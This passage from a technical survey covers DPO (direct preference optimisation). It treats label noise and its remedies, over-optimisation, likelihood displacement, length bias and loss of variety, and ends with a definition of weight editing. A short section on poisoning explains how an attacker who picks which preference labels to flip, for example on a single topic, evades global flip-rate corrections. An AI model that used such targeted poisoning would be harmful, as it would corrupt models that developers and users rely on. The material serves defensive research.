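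DPO weights each example by σ(−m), where m is the implicit reward margin of the response labelled better over the other. This makes the model more likely to memorise mislabelled pairs. Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped and the model has learned the general pattern well enough to give the better response a margin of 3. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.047, while a flipped pair, whose margin is −3, has a weight of 0.953, about 20 times as large. The flipped pairs' share of the total weight has risen from 10% at the start of training to 69%.

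At a margin of 2.2, the gradients from the correctly labelled and flipped pairs cancel, and strengthening the general pattern further no longer lowers the average loss. The loss can still fall if the model learns the peculiarities of individual pairs, and fitting the flipped pairs lowers it most. The weighting that helps DPO correct real mistakes early in training therefore concentrates later training on the flipped pairs.

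In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this concentration by training Pythia-2.8B for three epochs (passes through the data) on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with about 27,000 training pairs. They tracked how much of each batch's gradient energy, a measure of update size, came from the top 30% of pairs. This share rose during training, while margins and accuracy on held-out pairs stagnated or got worse. This confirms that a few pairs come to dominate, although some of them may be difficult rather than mislabelled.

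### Label smoothing and the debiased loss

The oldest remedy is conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023. Write ℓ(m) for the ordinary loss, −log σ(m). Conservative DPO mixes it with the loss for the opposite label:

L_cDPO = (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m)

This is label smoothing, a standard technique in classification that replaces a hard label with a probability. The weight of a pair with margin m becomes σ(−m) − ε. With ε = 0.1, the weight reaches zero at a margin of 2.2 and is negative beyond that, so training moves each pair's margin towards 2.2 instead of increasing it indefinitely.

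Conservative DPO addresses random flips and needs an estimate of their rate. It limits overconfidence but doesn't recover the true preference. In the earlier example, the flips have already reduced the preference from 90% to 74%, and smoothing with ε = 0.2 reduces it again to 64%. The target margin drops from 1.05 to 0.59, further from the correct 2.20.

Chowdhury and colleagues correct the bias by subtracting the second term instead of adding it. Their loss, robust DPO (rDPO), is

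L_rDPO = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

This works because the loss, averaged over the two labels a pair can receive, equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels. The pair receives the correct label with probability 1 − ε, which gives the formula above, and the flipped label with probability ε, which exchanges m and −m in that formula. In the average, the coefficient of ℓ(−m) is zero and the coefficient of ℓ(m) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The target margin therefore returns to 2.20.

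The correction raises the weight of each pair to σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε). This makes every update larger, including those from flipped pairs, which push the model in the wrong direction. Correct pairs are the majority, so the average update is still correct, but the result varies more from sample to sample. For models whose log-probabilities are linear in their parameters, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels.

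Robust DPO needs a value for ε, which the developer must either know or tune on held-out data. It also relies on averaging over many pairs. On a single pair, the loss falls without limit as the margin m grows, because the term ε · ℓ(−m) is subtracted. The proof rules this out by bounding the parameters, but a large language model trained for a long time has no such bound, so robust DPO could make memorisation worse.

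The main experiment suits the method well. Chowdhury and colleagues used a film-review task like the one in the original DPO experiments. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in the sentiment classifier's score and trained on 10,000 of them, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. After 1,000 steps, DPO had an average reward of 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. In RLHF with PPO, the flips lowered the reward from 0.99 to 0.78, and the same correction in the reward model raised it to 0.94.

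With real labels from the HH dataset, the gains were smaller. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much each method improved the starting model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses. For Llama 2 7B, the improvement was 45.8% with DPO, 39.2% with cDPO and 51.2% with rDPO, with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Distributionally robust DPO

A developer rarely knows the flip rate. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose a loss that does without it, called Dr. DPO:

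L_DrDPO = −β′ · log E[exp(−ℓ(m) / β′)]

Here E is the average over pairs, and β′ is a setting separate from β. When β′ is very large, the formula reduces to the ordinary average loss. At smaller values, pairs with a high loss count for less, because each pair's gradient has an extra weight proportional to exp(−ℓ(m)/β′). These weights average 1 over the data. For two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the extra weights are 1.42 and 0.58 at β′ = 1, and about 2 and 0 at β′ = 0.1.

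Dr. DPO is named after distributionally robust optimisation, which usually means training against the reweighting of the data that makes the loss largest. Dr. DPO does something closer to the opposite, using the reweighting, within a limited distance of the dataset, under which the labels fit the model best. This helps with flipped labels, which tend to fit badly and so get less weight.

At the default setting, β′ = 1, the extra weight is proportional to σ(m). Multiplying it by DPO's own weight gives σ(m) · σ(−m), which is the same at a margin of 3 as at −3. In the earlier example, where 10% of the labels are flipped, the flipped pairs' share of the total weight therefore stays at 10% instead of rising to 69%.

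Dr. DPO addresses flips without an estimate of their rate, but it makes real disagreement harder for the model to represent. At β′ = 1, the loss no longer has a finite target margin, so any preference held by more than half of labellers keeps pushing the margin up. With enough training, Dr. DPO would then treat a sincere 60–40 split as if it were unanimous. Larger values of β′ have a milder effect. At β′ = 2, the target margin is twice the observed log-odds, so the observed 74% gives a margin of 2.09, which happens to be close to the true 2.20.

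Wu and colleagues compared the methods by training Pythia-2.8B on the HH dataset with between 0% and 40% of the labels reversed at random. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. The win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the model's response over the dataset's preferred one.

| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 20% flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
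|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 61.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every noise level, but its accuracy still fell by 7.4 points as the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 40%, compared with 8.4 points for DPO. The win rates are harder to interpret, because Dr. DPO's rose by five points when Wu and colleagues corrupted the labels. Nothing in the method explains why wrong labels should help, so small differences in win rate mean little.

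Wu and colleagues also tested whether a lower β could make up for flipped labels. It did not, but it did help when the reference model had been fine-tuned on poor text, which they treat as a separate kind of noise.

In a newer comparison, Liu, Yang and colleagues trained four models on the safety labels of PKU-SafeRLHF without flipping any of them. On Llama 3 8B, the win rate was 59.5% for cDPO, 69.2% for DPO, 82.1% for rDPO and 82.5% for Dr. DPO. On four other safety benchmarks, the average rate of unsafe responses was 30.7% for cDPO, 22.9% for DPO, 4.0% for rDPO and 2.1% for Dr. DPO.

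These large differences could mean that the original labels are noisy. But the methods also rank in order of the margin their losses target, from cDPO with the smallest to Dr. DPO with the largest. A larger target margin can make a model safer within one epoch even if every label is correct. The results are good evidence that rDPO and Dr. DPO work on this task, but weaker evidence that they work by removing noise.

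### Judging pairs one at a time

Conservative and robust DPO apply one flip rate to the whole dataset, although labellers make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead gives each example its own flip probability. This requires a model of which pairs are error-prone, and Luo and colleagues note that the method is consistent (it converges on the right answer as data accumulate) only if that model is correct.

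Luo and colleagues instead estimate a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 for each pair during training. The probability of the label is then

P(label) = w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m)

A weight w of 1 on a preference pair gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 removes the pair's influence, and 0 reverses its label. A separate free weight for each pair could let the model fit any dataset, so a penalty keeps w at exactly 1 unless the model's preference contradicts the label strongly enough. The method, RW-DPO, starts from an ordinary DPO run and does not require knowing the flip rate, but that first run must learn roughly the right preferences.

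Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any such method can detect flipped labels. When someone knows the true margin d of a pair and considers a flip as likely as not, their best guess about whether a single label was flipped is still wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 10% at a margin of 2.2 and 27% at a margin of 1. One unexpected label is not enough to distinguish an error from the honest choice of a minority. Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of the order of log n, or about 11.5 for 100,000 pairs. Second opinions on doubtful pairs would add information that changing the loss cannot.

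Detecting only some of the wrong labels can still help. Luo and colleagues report that as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, RW-DPO's win rate did not fall and was higher than that of DPO trained on clean labels. RW-DPO matched the strongest recent competitor, and its corrections were concentrated on the wrong labels.

*CompassDPO* intervenes more cautiously. It leaves the labels unchanged for the first 30% of training, because early margins are unreliable. After that, it mixes in the opposite label for a few pairs in each batch with strongly negative margins, up to a fixed limit. It also reduces the highest losses in each batch towards a cap, so that difficult pairs still contribute to training without dominating it. On Llama 3 8B, its win rate was 84.0%, slightly above Dr. DPO's 82.5%. Its advantage over ordinary DPO and the other variants was clearest when Liu, Yang and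 colleagues deliberately flipped labels.

### Weighting and filtering by confidence

The judgement about a pair can also come from a separate model. Afzali and colleagues train a small model on the human-labelled part of a dataset, using the Bradley–Terry loss, and let it label the remaining pairs. If it gives the two responses scores s₁ and s₂, with s₁ the higher, the confidence weight is

C = 2 · σ(s₁ − s₂) − 1

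The method then multiplies the DPO loss on the pair by C. A score difference of 0 gives a weight of 0, a difference of 1 gives 0.46 and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. The method needs no flip rate, but it needs enough trustworthy human labels to train the small model. It reduces the influence of near-ties and pairs that people would probably dispute.

On the HH dataset, this procedure scored 70.3% with 20% of the human annotations, compared with 69.7% for standard DPO with all of them. The score is the share of prompts for which a reward model rates the trained model's response above that of the supervised model it started from. The 0.6-point gap comes from a single run. In a separate comparison on the same dataset, a 1.3-billion-weight model scored 69.9% with 30% of the annotations and 71.9% with all of them. The 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 instead scored higher with 30% of the annotations (75.2%)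 than with all of them (72.7%).

The two procedures also start from different supervised models, because Afzali and colleagues fine-tuned each one on the responses its own labeller had chosen. The scores therefore probably measure improvement over different baselines. The safest reading is that confidence weighting can save much of the annotation cost at similar quality. Repeated runs and human judges are needed to support the stronger claim that a small model's labels are better than people's.

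Labels from a model that agrees with people less than 70% of the time can still be useful, probably because the model's errors are more consistent than human labellers' errors. The model has learned what thousands of labellers have in common, so its labels leave out much of the individual variation and are easier for a larger model to learn.

Filtering, a cruder alternative to weighting, keeps only the pairs with the highest confidence. On the HH dataset, the 1.3-billion-weight model scored 67.7% with the top 30% of pairs, 68.2% with the top 40%, and 69.9% with weighting. The best cut-off differed between datasets, so a developer would have to find it by trial. A strict filter also removes the close cases, which include many of the pairs that could teach a model fine distinctions.

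### Bias and poisoning

None of these remedies corrects a bias that most labellers share. Suppose length adds 0.5 to the perceived reward of the longer response. The observed log-odds include this 0.5 in every pair where the lengths differ, and DPO learns it as part of the preference. More data make the estimate more precise but do not remove the error. Confidence weighting may strengthen the bias, because a small model trained on the same labels will be most confident where one response is much longer. To correct for length, someone must first decide that it should not count, and then balance the pairs or adjust the loss.

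Poisoning is difficult for a different reason, since the attacker chooses which labels to flip. Reversing one label changes that pair's gradient from −βσ(−m)g to +βσ(m)g. Because σ(−m) and σ(m) add up to 1, the change is βg whatever the current margin m. An attacker therefore does the most damage by choosing pairs whose g points in the desired direction. In a log-linear model, g is the fixed difference between the features of the two responses, so the attacker can select the pairs before training begins.

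*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies attacks that flip preference labels. It gives proofs for log-linear models, and its main experiment uses SHP, a dataset of preferences drawn from Reddit votes. Its experiments on nonlinear models, which include language models, are preliminary.

Correcting the loss for a global flip rate gives little protection against a targeted attack. If an attacker reverses every pair about one company and those pairs make up 1% of the data, the flip rate is 1% overall but 100% on that topic. Setting ε, the assumed flip rate, to 0.01 changes the loss very little, so the model still learns the reversed preference.

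Methods that judge each pair have a better chance if what the model learns from the other 99% carries over to the poisoned topic. Luo and colleagues' consistency proof allows the flips to depend on the pairs' content, but it covers a linear model with growing margins and a good first fit. If the clean data contain nothing similar to the poisoned pairs, the false labels are the only evidence about that topic, and the developer has to check where those labels came from.

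## Over-optimisation and the loss of probability on preferred responses

Even with correct labels, training with DPO for as long as the loss falls can make a model's responses worse while its margins on the training pairs improve. The preferred responses in the data also often lose probability.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

The term "over-optimisation" comes from RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels and then optimised language models against the proxy. Because the proxy is an imperfect copy, pushing its score too high can lower the gold score.

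DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward can also be over-optimised. When this happens, the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses in the training pairs keeps growing, while an outside judge rates the model's responses lower.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) measured this on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights for one pass through the data, using seven values of β and the DPO loss or one of two related losses, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset at four checkpoints during training and again at the end.

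Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference model increased. With a loose constraint (a low β), most of the 6.9B models performed best after 25% of the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. Repeated exposure to the same pairs cannot explain this, because the models had seen each pair at most once. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation than the 1B model, which drifted furthest from its reference and started to decline almost immediately.

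A formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF also describes these curves:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

Here R is the win rate, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve rises until d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. Its fitting error is half that of a parabola in the KL divergence, but a parabola in d fits about as well. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that it follows this particular formula.

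Training statistics do not show where the peak is. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between the win rate and either the loss or the share of pairs with a positive margin. A developer who watches only these numbers could train well past the best model without noticing.

Pythia models were weak even in 2024, so a test on a newer model is useful. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) started from the supervised checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B Instruct and trained it on about 209,000 pairs from Olmo's own DPO dataset, with β between 0.2 and 0.002. Averaged over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, DPO did best near β = 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002. This shows that a very loose constraint still causes general damage in a much better model. It is weaker evidence about the gradual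 decline in summary quality, as judged by GPT-4, because these benchmarks measure capability rather than how people rate the responses.

### Why β can stop restraining the model

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the drift, based on pairs in which one response always wins.

1. The DPO loss on a pair, −log σ(m), gets smaller whenever the margin m grows. Only labels that point the other way can give it a finite minimum.
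2. Suppose every label in the data favours A over B. The average loss then approaches its minimum only as m goes to infinity.
3. The margin is β times the difference between the two log-ratios. For any β above zero, an infinite margin requires an infinite difference.
4. The reference model gives A some positive probability, and training cannot raise A's probability above 1, so A's log-ratio has an upper limit. The infinite difference has to come from B, whose probability goes to zero.
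5. This happens whether β is 0.1 or 10, so β no longer sets how far the model moves from the reference.

The second premise holds for every pair with a single label, which is most pairs in practice. RLHF's reward model is trained on the same unanimous labels, but its training ends with a finite reward for each response, and the KL penalty then limits how far the language model moves to increase its reward. DPO does both steps at once and has no separate penalty. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey from 2024, says this weakens the KL regularisation and can lead to overfitting.

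The argument is about the minimum of the loss, and real training stops well before that. The weight of each pair shrinks as its margin grows, so the margin moves towards infinity slowly. Rafailov and colleagues found that β still had a clear effect on the final KL divergence under all three losses. This suggests that β restrains the model early in training and that its effect gradually weakens.

### IPO and its finite target

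Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace the objective with a more general one, which maximises

average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from the model in training, y′ from a fixed comparison model, and Ψ is any function that does not decrease. If Ψ is the log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)], and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, this is the objective of RLHF and DPO. The log-odds are infinite when p is 1, which is the source of the trouble. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(p) = p instead, which never exceeds 1. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes, this also removes the need for the Bradley–Terry model. With m again for the margin, the loss on a pair is

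L_IPO = (m − 1/2)²

The loss is zero at a margin of one half and rises again beyond that. At that margin, the log-ratios differ by 1/(2β), which is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 0.5 nats at β = 1. When labels conflict and A wins a share p of them, the average loss is lowest at a margin of p − 1/2.

| Share of labels for A | DPO's target margin | IPO's target margin |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
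| 100% | Infinite | 0.50 |

In the experiments on Reddit summaries, IPO ended closer to the reference model than DPO at the same β and was less prone to over-optimisation. The 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or none. (Rafailov and colleagues set the target margin at 1 rather than one half, which allows IPO twice as much movement at a given β.)

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO's fixed target strengthens the training signal on pairs where the true difference is small and dampens it on pairs where the difference is large. The target is also measured relative to the reference model, so a model can reach it and still favour the rejected response. If the reference gives the rejected response 8 nats more log-probability than the preferred one and β is 0.1, IPO's loss reaches zero with the rejected response still 3 nats ahead. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn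 Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens whenever the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2β) nats.

IPO also limits useful changes to the model. Gopalan and colleagues tested it on their model with three responses and one adjustable parameter. When the dataset contained mostly misleading comparisons, the average reward fell by about 0.11 with DPO and 0.03 with IPO. When it contained equal numbers of each comparison, the reward rose by 0.17 with DPO but only 0.03 with IPO. On Olmo 3, with β = 0.1 for both methods, Dutulescu and colleagues measured average gains of 1.2 points for DPO and 0.8 for IPO over the supervised checkpoint. This difference is too small to mean much, but it gives no reason to choose IPO when β is already in a safe range.

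### Likelihood displacement

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises a different objection to IPO that also applies to DPO. Both losses control the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses, but neither loss keeps either response's probability close to its value under the reference model.

In the earlier worked example with β = 0.1, log-ratios of +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one gave a margin of 0.5. Log-ratios of −10 and −15 give the same margin and DPO loss, and IPO's loss is zero in both cases. But in the second case, the preferred response is about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model. This outcome, in which the preferred response loses probability although the margin grows, is called likelihood displacement.

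The gradient shows when it happens. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response. A small step of ordinary gradient descent on this one pair changes them as follows, where s is a positive number that combines the learning rate, β and the weight of the pair:

change in log π(y_w | x) = s · (g_w · g_w − g_w · g_l)

change in log π(y_l | x) = s · (g_w · g_l − g_l · g_l)

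The first change minus the second is s times the squared length of g_w − g_l, which is never negative, so the margin does not shrink. But the preferred response loses probability whenever g_w · g_l is larger than g_w · g_w. For example, if g_w is (1, 1) and g_l is (2, 1), the preferred response's log-probability falls by s and the rejected response's by 2s. Displacement therefore occurs when the rejected response's gradient points in a similar direction to g_w and extends further than g_w along g_w's direction.

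Similar responses tend to have similar gradients. In *Smaug* (2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues drew attention to this for pairs that differ in only a few tokens, such as a correct calculation and a copy with one wrong digit. Before the wrong digit, both responses have the same tokens in the same context, so their log-probabilities cancel in the loss. After the wrong digit, the tokens are the same but their contexts differ slightly. Training lowers the probability of these later tokens in the rejected response, and because the contexts are so similar, it tends to lower it in the preferred response too.

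### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all responses add up to one, so if the preferred and rejected responses together lose probability, other responses must gain it. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland explained one way this happens, which they called the squeezing effect.

At each position the model computes a score for every token and turns the scores into probabilities. When a gradient step of size s lowers the log-probability of a token with probability p, that token's score falls by s · (1 − p). The score of every other token rises by s times its own probability, so the most probable of these rises the most.

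Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%. A step of size 2 that pushes down the last one changes them to about 87%, 9%, 3% and 0.04%. The last token had only one percentage point to lose, so nearly all of the most probable token's 17-point gain came from the two middle tokens. If the preferred response depends on one of those, it becomes less likely. In the same context, DPO's upward push on the preferred token would more than offset this loss. But once the two responses have diverged, the two pushes act in different contexts, and the offset is no longer guaranteed.

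A step of the same size against the 70% token has a milder effect. That token falls to about 48%, and the alternatives all rise, to about 37%, 13% and 1.3%. Squeezing is therefore worst when the model would hardly ever write the rejected response, which is common in datasets taken from other models.

Rafailov and colleagues showed the loss of probability in a toy problem. A small recurrent network chose among three options at each step of a short sequence, and the dataset contained a single preference between two sequences. They first trained the network on the preferred sequence with supervised learning, then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC. With all three, the sequences in the pair lost probability, and a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data. The loss functions allow this because they depend only on the compared responses.

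For a real response of several hundred tokens, the probability lost is tiny in absolute terms. The practical concern is that the same update also changes the probability of every similar response. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues showed that training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Both responses were refusals in many of the training pairs, and lowering the probability of one refusal lowered that of refusals in general.

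### When the fall is harmless

A falling probability on preferred responses is not always a sign of damage. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO, so those responses resemble what the reference model itself writes. Their average log-ratio is then approximately

−KL(π_ref ‖ π)

which is zero at the start and negative as soon as the model differs from its reference. Some fall is therefore unavoidable if training is to change anything.

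For example, suppose a prompt has four acceptable responses and the reference model gives each 25%. Training raises the best one to 70% and lowers the other three to 10% each. The average log-ratio of the four is then about −0.43, but the model gives the best response far more often than before.

The summarisation experiments are consistent with this account. As the preferred responses lost probability, win rates at first rose, then levelled off and fell. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that, under the usual training procedure, some decrease is necessary for improvement. Their result is compatible with the refusal experiment because the effect depends on which responses gain probability. The user benefits if a preferred summary loses probability to a better one, but the training has failed if a refusal loses probability to instructions for something dangerous. The log-probability of the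 preferred response doesn't distinguish these cases, so a developer has to read or score what the model writes.

### Length and lost variety

DPO models often over-optimise for length. The implicit reward adds up log-ratios over tokens, so a small gain per token counts for more in a longer response. A gain of 0.02 nats per token comes to 2 nats over 100 tokens and 10 nats over 500. If labellers also tend to prefer longer answers, DPO amplifies that tendency. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work by Park and colleagues in which DPO models wrote longer and longer responses throughout training, even after their true win rate had stopped improving.

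Rafailov and colleagues fitted a linear regression of implicit reward on response length, using responses that the models wrote to held-out prompts. Length explained much more of the reward in the 1B model than in the larger ones, and at every size it explained more when the constraint on KL divergence was tight. They hypothesise that a model with little capacity or a tight KL constraint learns the simplest feature that distinguishes preferred from rejected responses. A high β therefore protects against drift but may leave the model relying more on length.

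The example with four acceptable responses also shows a loss of variety. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied this loss with data in which people wrote all the responses and also voted on them. They started from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. If the reference model exactly matches the distribution of human answers, any reward that differs between answers moves the optimum away from that distribution, and reversing the reward does too. For example, when an even split between two answers becomes 73% to 27%, the KL divergence from the human distribution is 0.12, whichever answer gains.

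To test this without the complications of DPO, Yuan and colleagues used weighted supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct on answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange. They weighted all the answers to a question equally in one version, and favoured popular or unpopular answers in others. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the models trained with the strongest weighting in either direction gave unseen human answers a lower likelihood than the equally weighted model did. They also shuffled the preference weights at random among the answers to each question, ten times per combination. All 40 of these models lost likelihood too, each at least as much as the model trained with the genuine weights. The loss therefore comes from the unequal weighting itself, and the preferences determine which answers gain.

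DPO had a similar effect. When the starting model had already learned to imitate the human answers, DPO on pairs of those answers lowered the likelihood of unseen human answers and moved the model's responses further from them in all four combinations. When DPO started from the unmodified chat models, the likelihood of human answers usually fell too, but the generated responses moved closer to human ones in three of the four combinations. In that case, the model learned something from the pairs about how people write as well as what they prefer.

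The developer of an assistant may want this narrowing, since many human answers are brief or incomplete, but it is a defect in a model meant to simulate survey respondents. It occurs even when the labels are perfect and training reaches the exact optimum, so better data or earlier stopping would reduce it only to the extent that the model learns less of the preference.

### Changing the loss

The most direct remedy for displacement is to add a likelihood term, −α · log π(y_w | x), to the DPO loss. SLiC-HF, a method from the same period as DPO, similarly combines a ranking loss with a likelihood term on a good response, according to the formula in Liu and colleagues' survey. The added term pulls the model towards one particular response, which is harmful when the model already writes better ones. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, for example, further supervised training on the preferred responses lowered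 the benchmark average.

DPO-Positive, the method that Pal and colleagues proposed, applies a penalty only when the preferred response has fallen below its reference probability. It replaces the margin m in the DPO loss with

m − β · λ · max(0, log [π_ref(y_w | x) / π(y_w | x)])

where λ sets the strength. The penalty is zero for a preferred response that has gained probability. But it also blocks the harmless kind of displacement, and λ is one more setting to tune. Nor does it help when the data contain the wrong mix of comparisons. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, DPO-Positive put the three responses in the wrong order, just as DPO and IPO did.

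Huang, Zhan and colleagues changed the form of regularisation in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Their method, χ²-regularised preference optimisation, replaces the log-ratio log z, where z is the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), with

z + log z

The added z comes from the χ² divergence, which penalises large ratios much more heavily than the KL divergence. Suppose β is 0.1 and the data make a poorly covered response look better by one unit of reward than it is. Under the KL penalty alone, the error multiplies the response's probability by about 22,000 before rescaling. With the χ² term, the probability of a response that would otherwise have stayed at its reference level rises only about ninefold. Huang and colleagues prove that the method needs data that cover one good model well, rather than everything the trained model might produce. However, the trained model moves more slowly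 towards good responses that the reference model rarely writes. The formula still contains the logarithm, so a rejected response's probability can still fall towards zero, and the published loss caps the margin.

Dutulescu and colleagues instead weaken the penalty on parts of the rejected response. A rejected answer usually contains correct steps and sensible formatting, and DPO lowers the probability of those along with the mistake. Before training, their method, GAW-PO, computes the gradient of each rejected token and takes its dot product with the gradient of the preferred response and with the average gradient of all preferred responses in the dataset. The larger result is the token's score. GAW-PO divides the scores by the largest absolute score in the response and turns each into a weight σ(−score). The weights therefore lie between 0.27 and 0.73, compared with 1 in ordinary DPO, and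 are lowest for tokens that resemble preferred behaviour.

The two sets of log-ratios from earlier, which have the same DPO loss, show how these changes work. The losses below use β = 0.1, with λ = 5 for DPO-Positive. For GAW-PO, every rejected token has a weight of 0.489, the average in that method.

| Loss | Log-ratios +2 and −3 | Log-ratios −10 and −15 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.47 | 4.51 |
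| χ²-regularised (without the cap) | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Rejected tokens at weight 0.489 | 0.53 | 0.84 |

Halving the weight of the rejected response is thus enough to discourage displacement, whichever tokens get the lower weights. The experiments support this. At β = 0.002, where ordinary DPO collapsed on Olmo 3, GAW-PO averaged 47.8 over the 11 benchmarks, higher than DPO at any β. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 scored 45.7, and random weights scored 44.5. Most of the improvement over DPO at this β therefore comes from weakening the penalty on the rejected response, and choosing the right tokens adds about two points. The choice of tokens mattered more in coding, where GAW-PO scored 75.4% on HumanEval+ and uniform weights scored 62.4%.

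The method's advantage at the usual β of 0.1 is less certain. GAW-PO averaged 42.0 and DPO 41.0, but Dutulescu and colleagues trained GAW-PO at five times DPO's learning rate. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, although later runs on the same dataset can reuse the weights. The weighted loss does not follow from the KL-penalised objective, so DPO's guarantee about the optimum does not apply to it.

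### Changing the length term, the data or the training steps

Length normalisation divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, so that a long response cannot accumulate reward through length alone. SimPO, a popular method that does this, also drops the reference model, which saves memory but removes the limit on how far the model drifts. On Olmo 3 it averaged 40.6, slightly below DPO. Rafailov and colleagues instead added a length penalty to the DPO objective, though length is only one of the features that a model can exploit. With the 2.8B Pythia model, the penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may even have made it worse.

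Early stopping needs no new loss function. In the summarisation experiments, it would often have meant stopping after a quarter of the data. Because the loss and the accuracy on preference pairs do not predict response quality, the developer has to generate responses at several checkpoints and have people or a strong model judge them. The judge's biases affect which checkpoint is chosen.

Fresh on-policy pairs reduce squeezing because the rejected responses are ones the model is likely to write. They also give some control over responses that would otherwise gain probability unnoticed, but they require generating and judging new pairs. On-policy pairs do not prevent displacement when both responses are nearly the same, as with two refusals. To address this, Razin and colleagues filter out pairs whose responses have similar hidden states, which discards some of the data. Ren and Sutherland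 suggest supervised training on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more probable at the start, so lowering their probability squeezes the other responses less, but it also briefly trains the model to produce the behaviour that DPO is supposed to remove.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, borrow PPO's clipped probability ratio as a safeguard. Their method, P²O, takes a snapshot of the model before each batch and divides each response's current probability by its probability in the snapshot. The loss multiplies the implicit reward by this ratio, both unclipped and clipped to between 0.85 and 1.15, and uses the smaller of the two resulting margins. A separate KL penalty limits drift from the reference model over the whole run. The clipping range applies to the entire response, so the log-probability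 of a 100-token response can rise by an average of about 0.0014 nats per token before clipping begins.

With GPT-2, removing the clipping raised the KL divergence from about 0.8 to 61 and lowered accuracy on held-out pairs from 56% to 48%. Three updates per batch worked best, and at five the training collapsed even with clipping. On HH, P²O was four to eight points more accurate than DPO for all three models tested. On Orca, a set of reasoning preferences, it was more accurate than DPO with the smallest model (85% against 80%) but less accurate with GPT-2 medium (63% against 77%) and Llama 3.2 1B (73% against 80%). Each score comes from 100 pairs, which gives a standard error of about five points, and the models trained on only 400. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also measured accuracy on pairs rather than the quality of generated text, and in the larger summarisation experiments that accuracy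 did not predict which model wrote better.

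## What counts as post-hoc weight editing

Unlike the remedies for over-optimisation, weight editing does not use DPO's gradient training. Researchers disagree, however, about what "editing" covers. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) applies the word to any intervention after pre-training, which would include DPO. Uppaal and colleagues apply it to changes in a model's hidden states as well as its weights. Comparing weight editing with DPO requires a narrower definition than either of these.

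### A working definition

A weight edit meets three conditions:

- The change lasts in the weights, so anyone who loads the saved model gets the new behaviour.
- The developer calculates the change directly and does not reach it by gradient training on preferences.
- The edited model runs like the original, with the same architecture and no extra computation per token.

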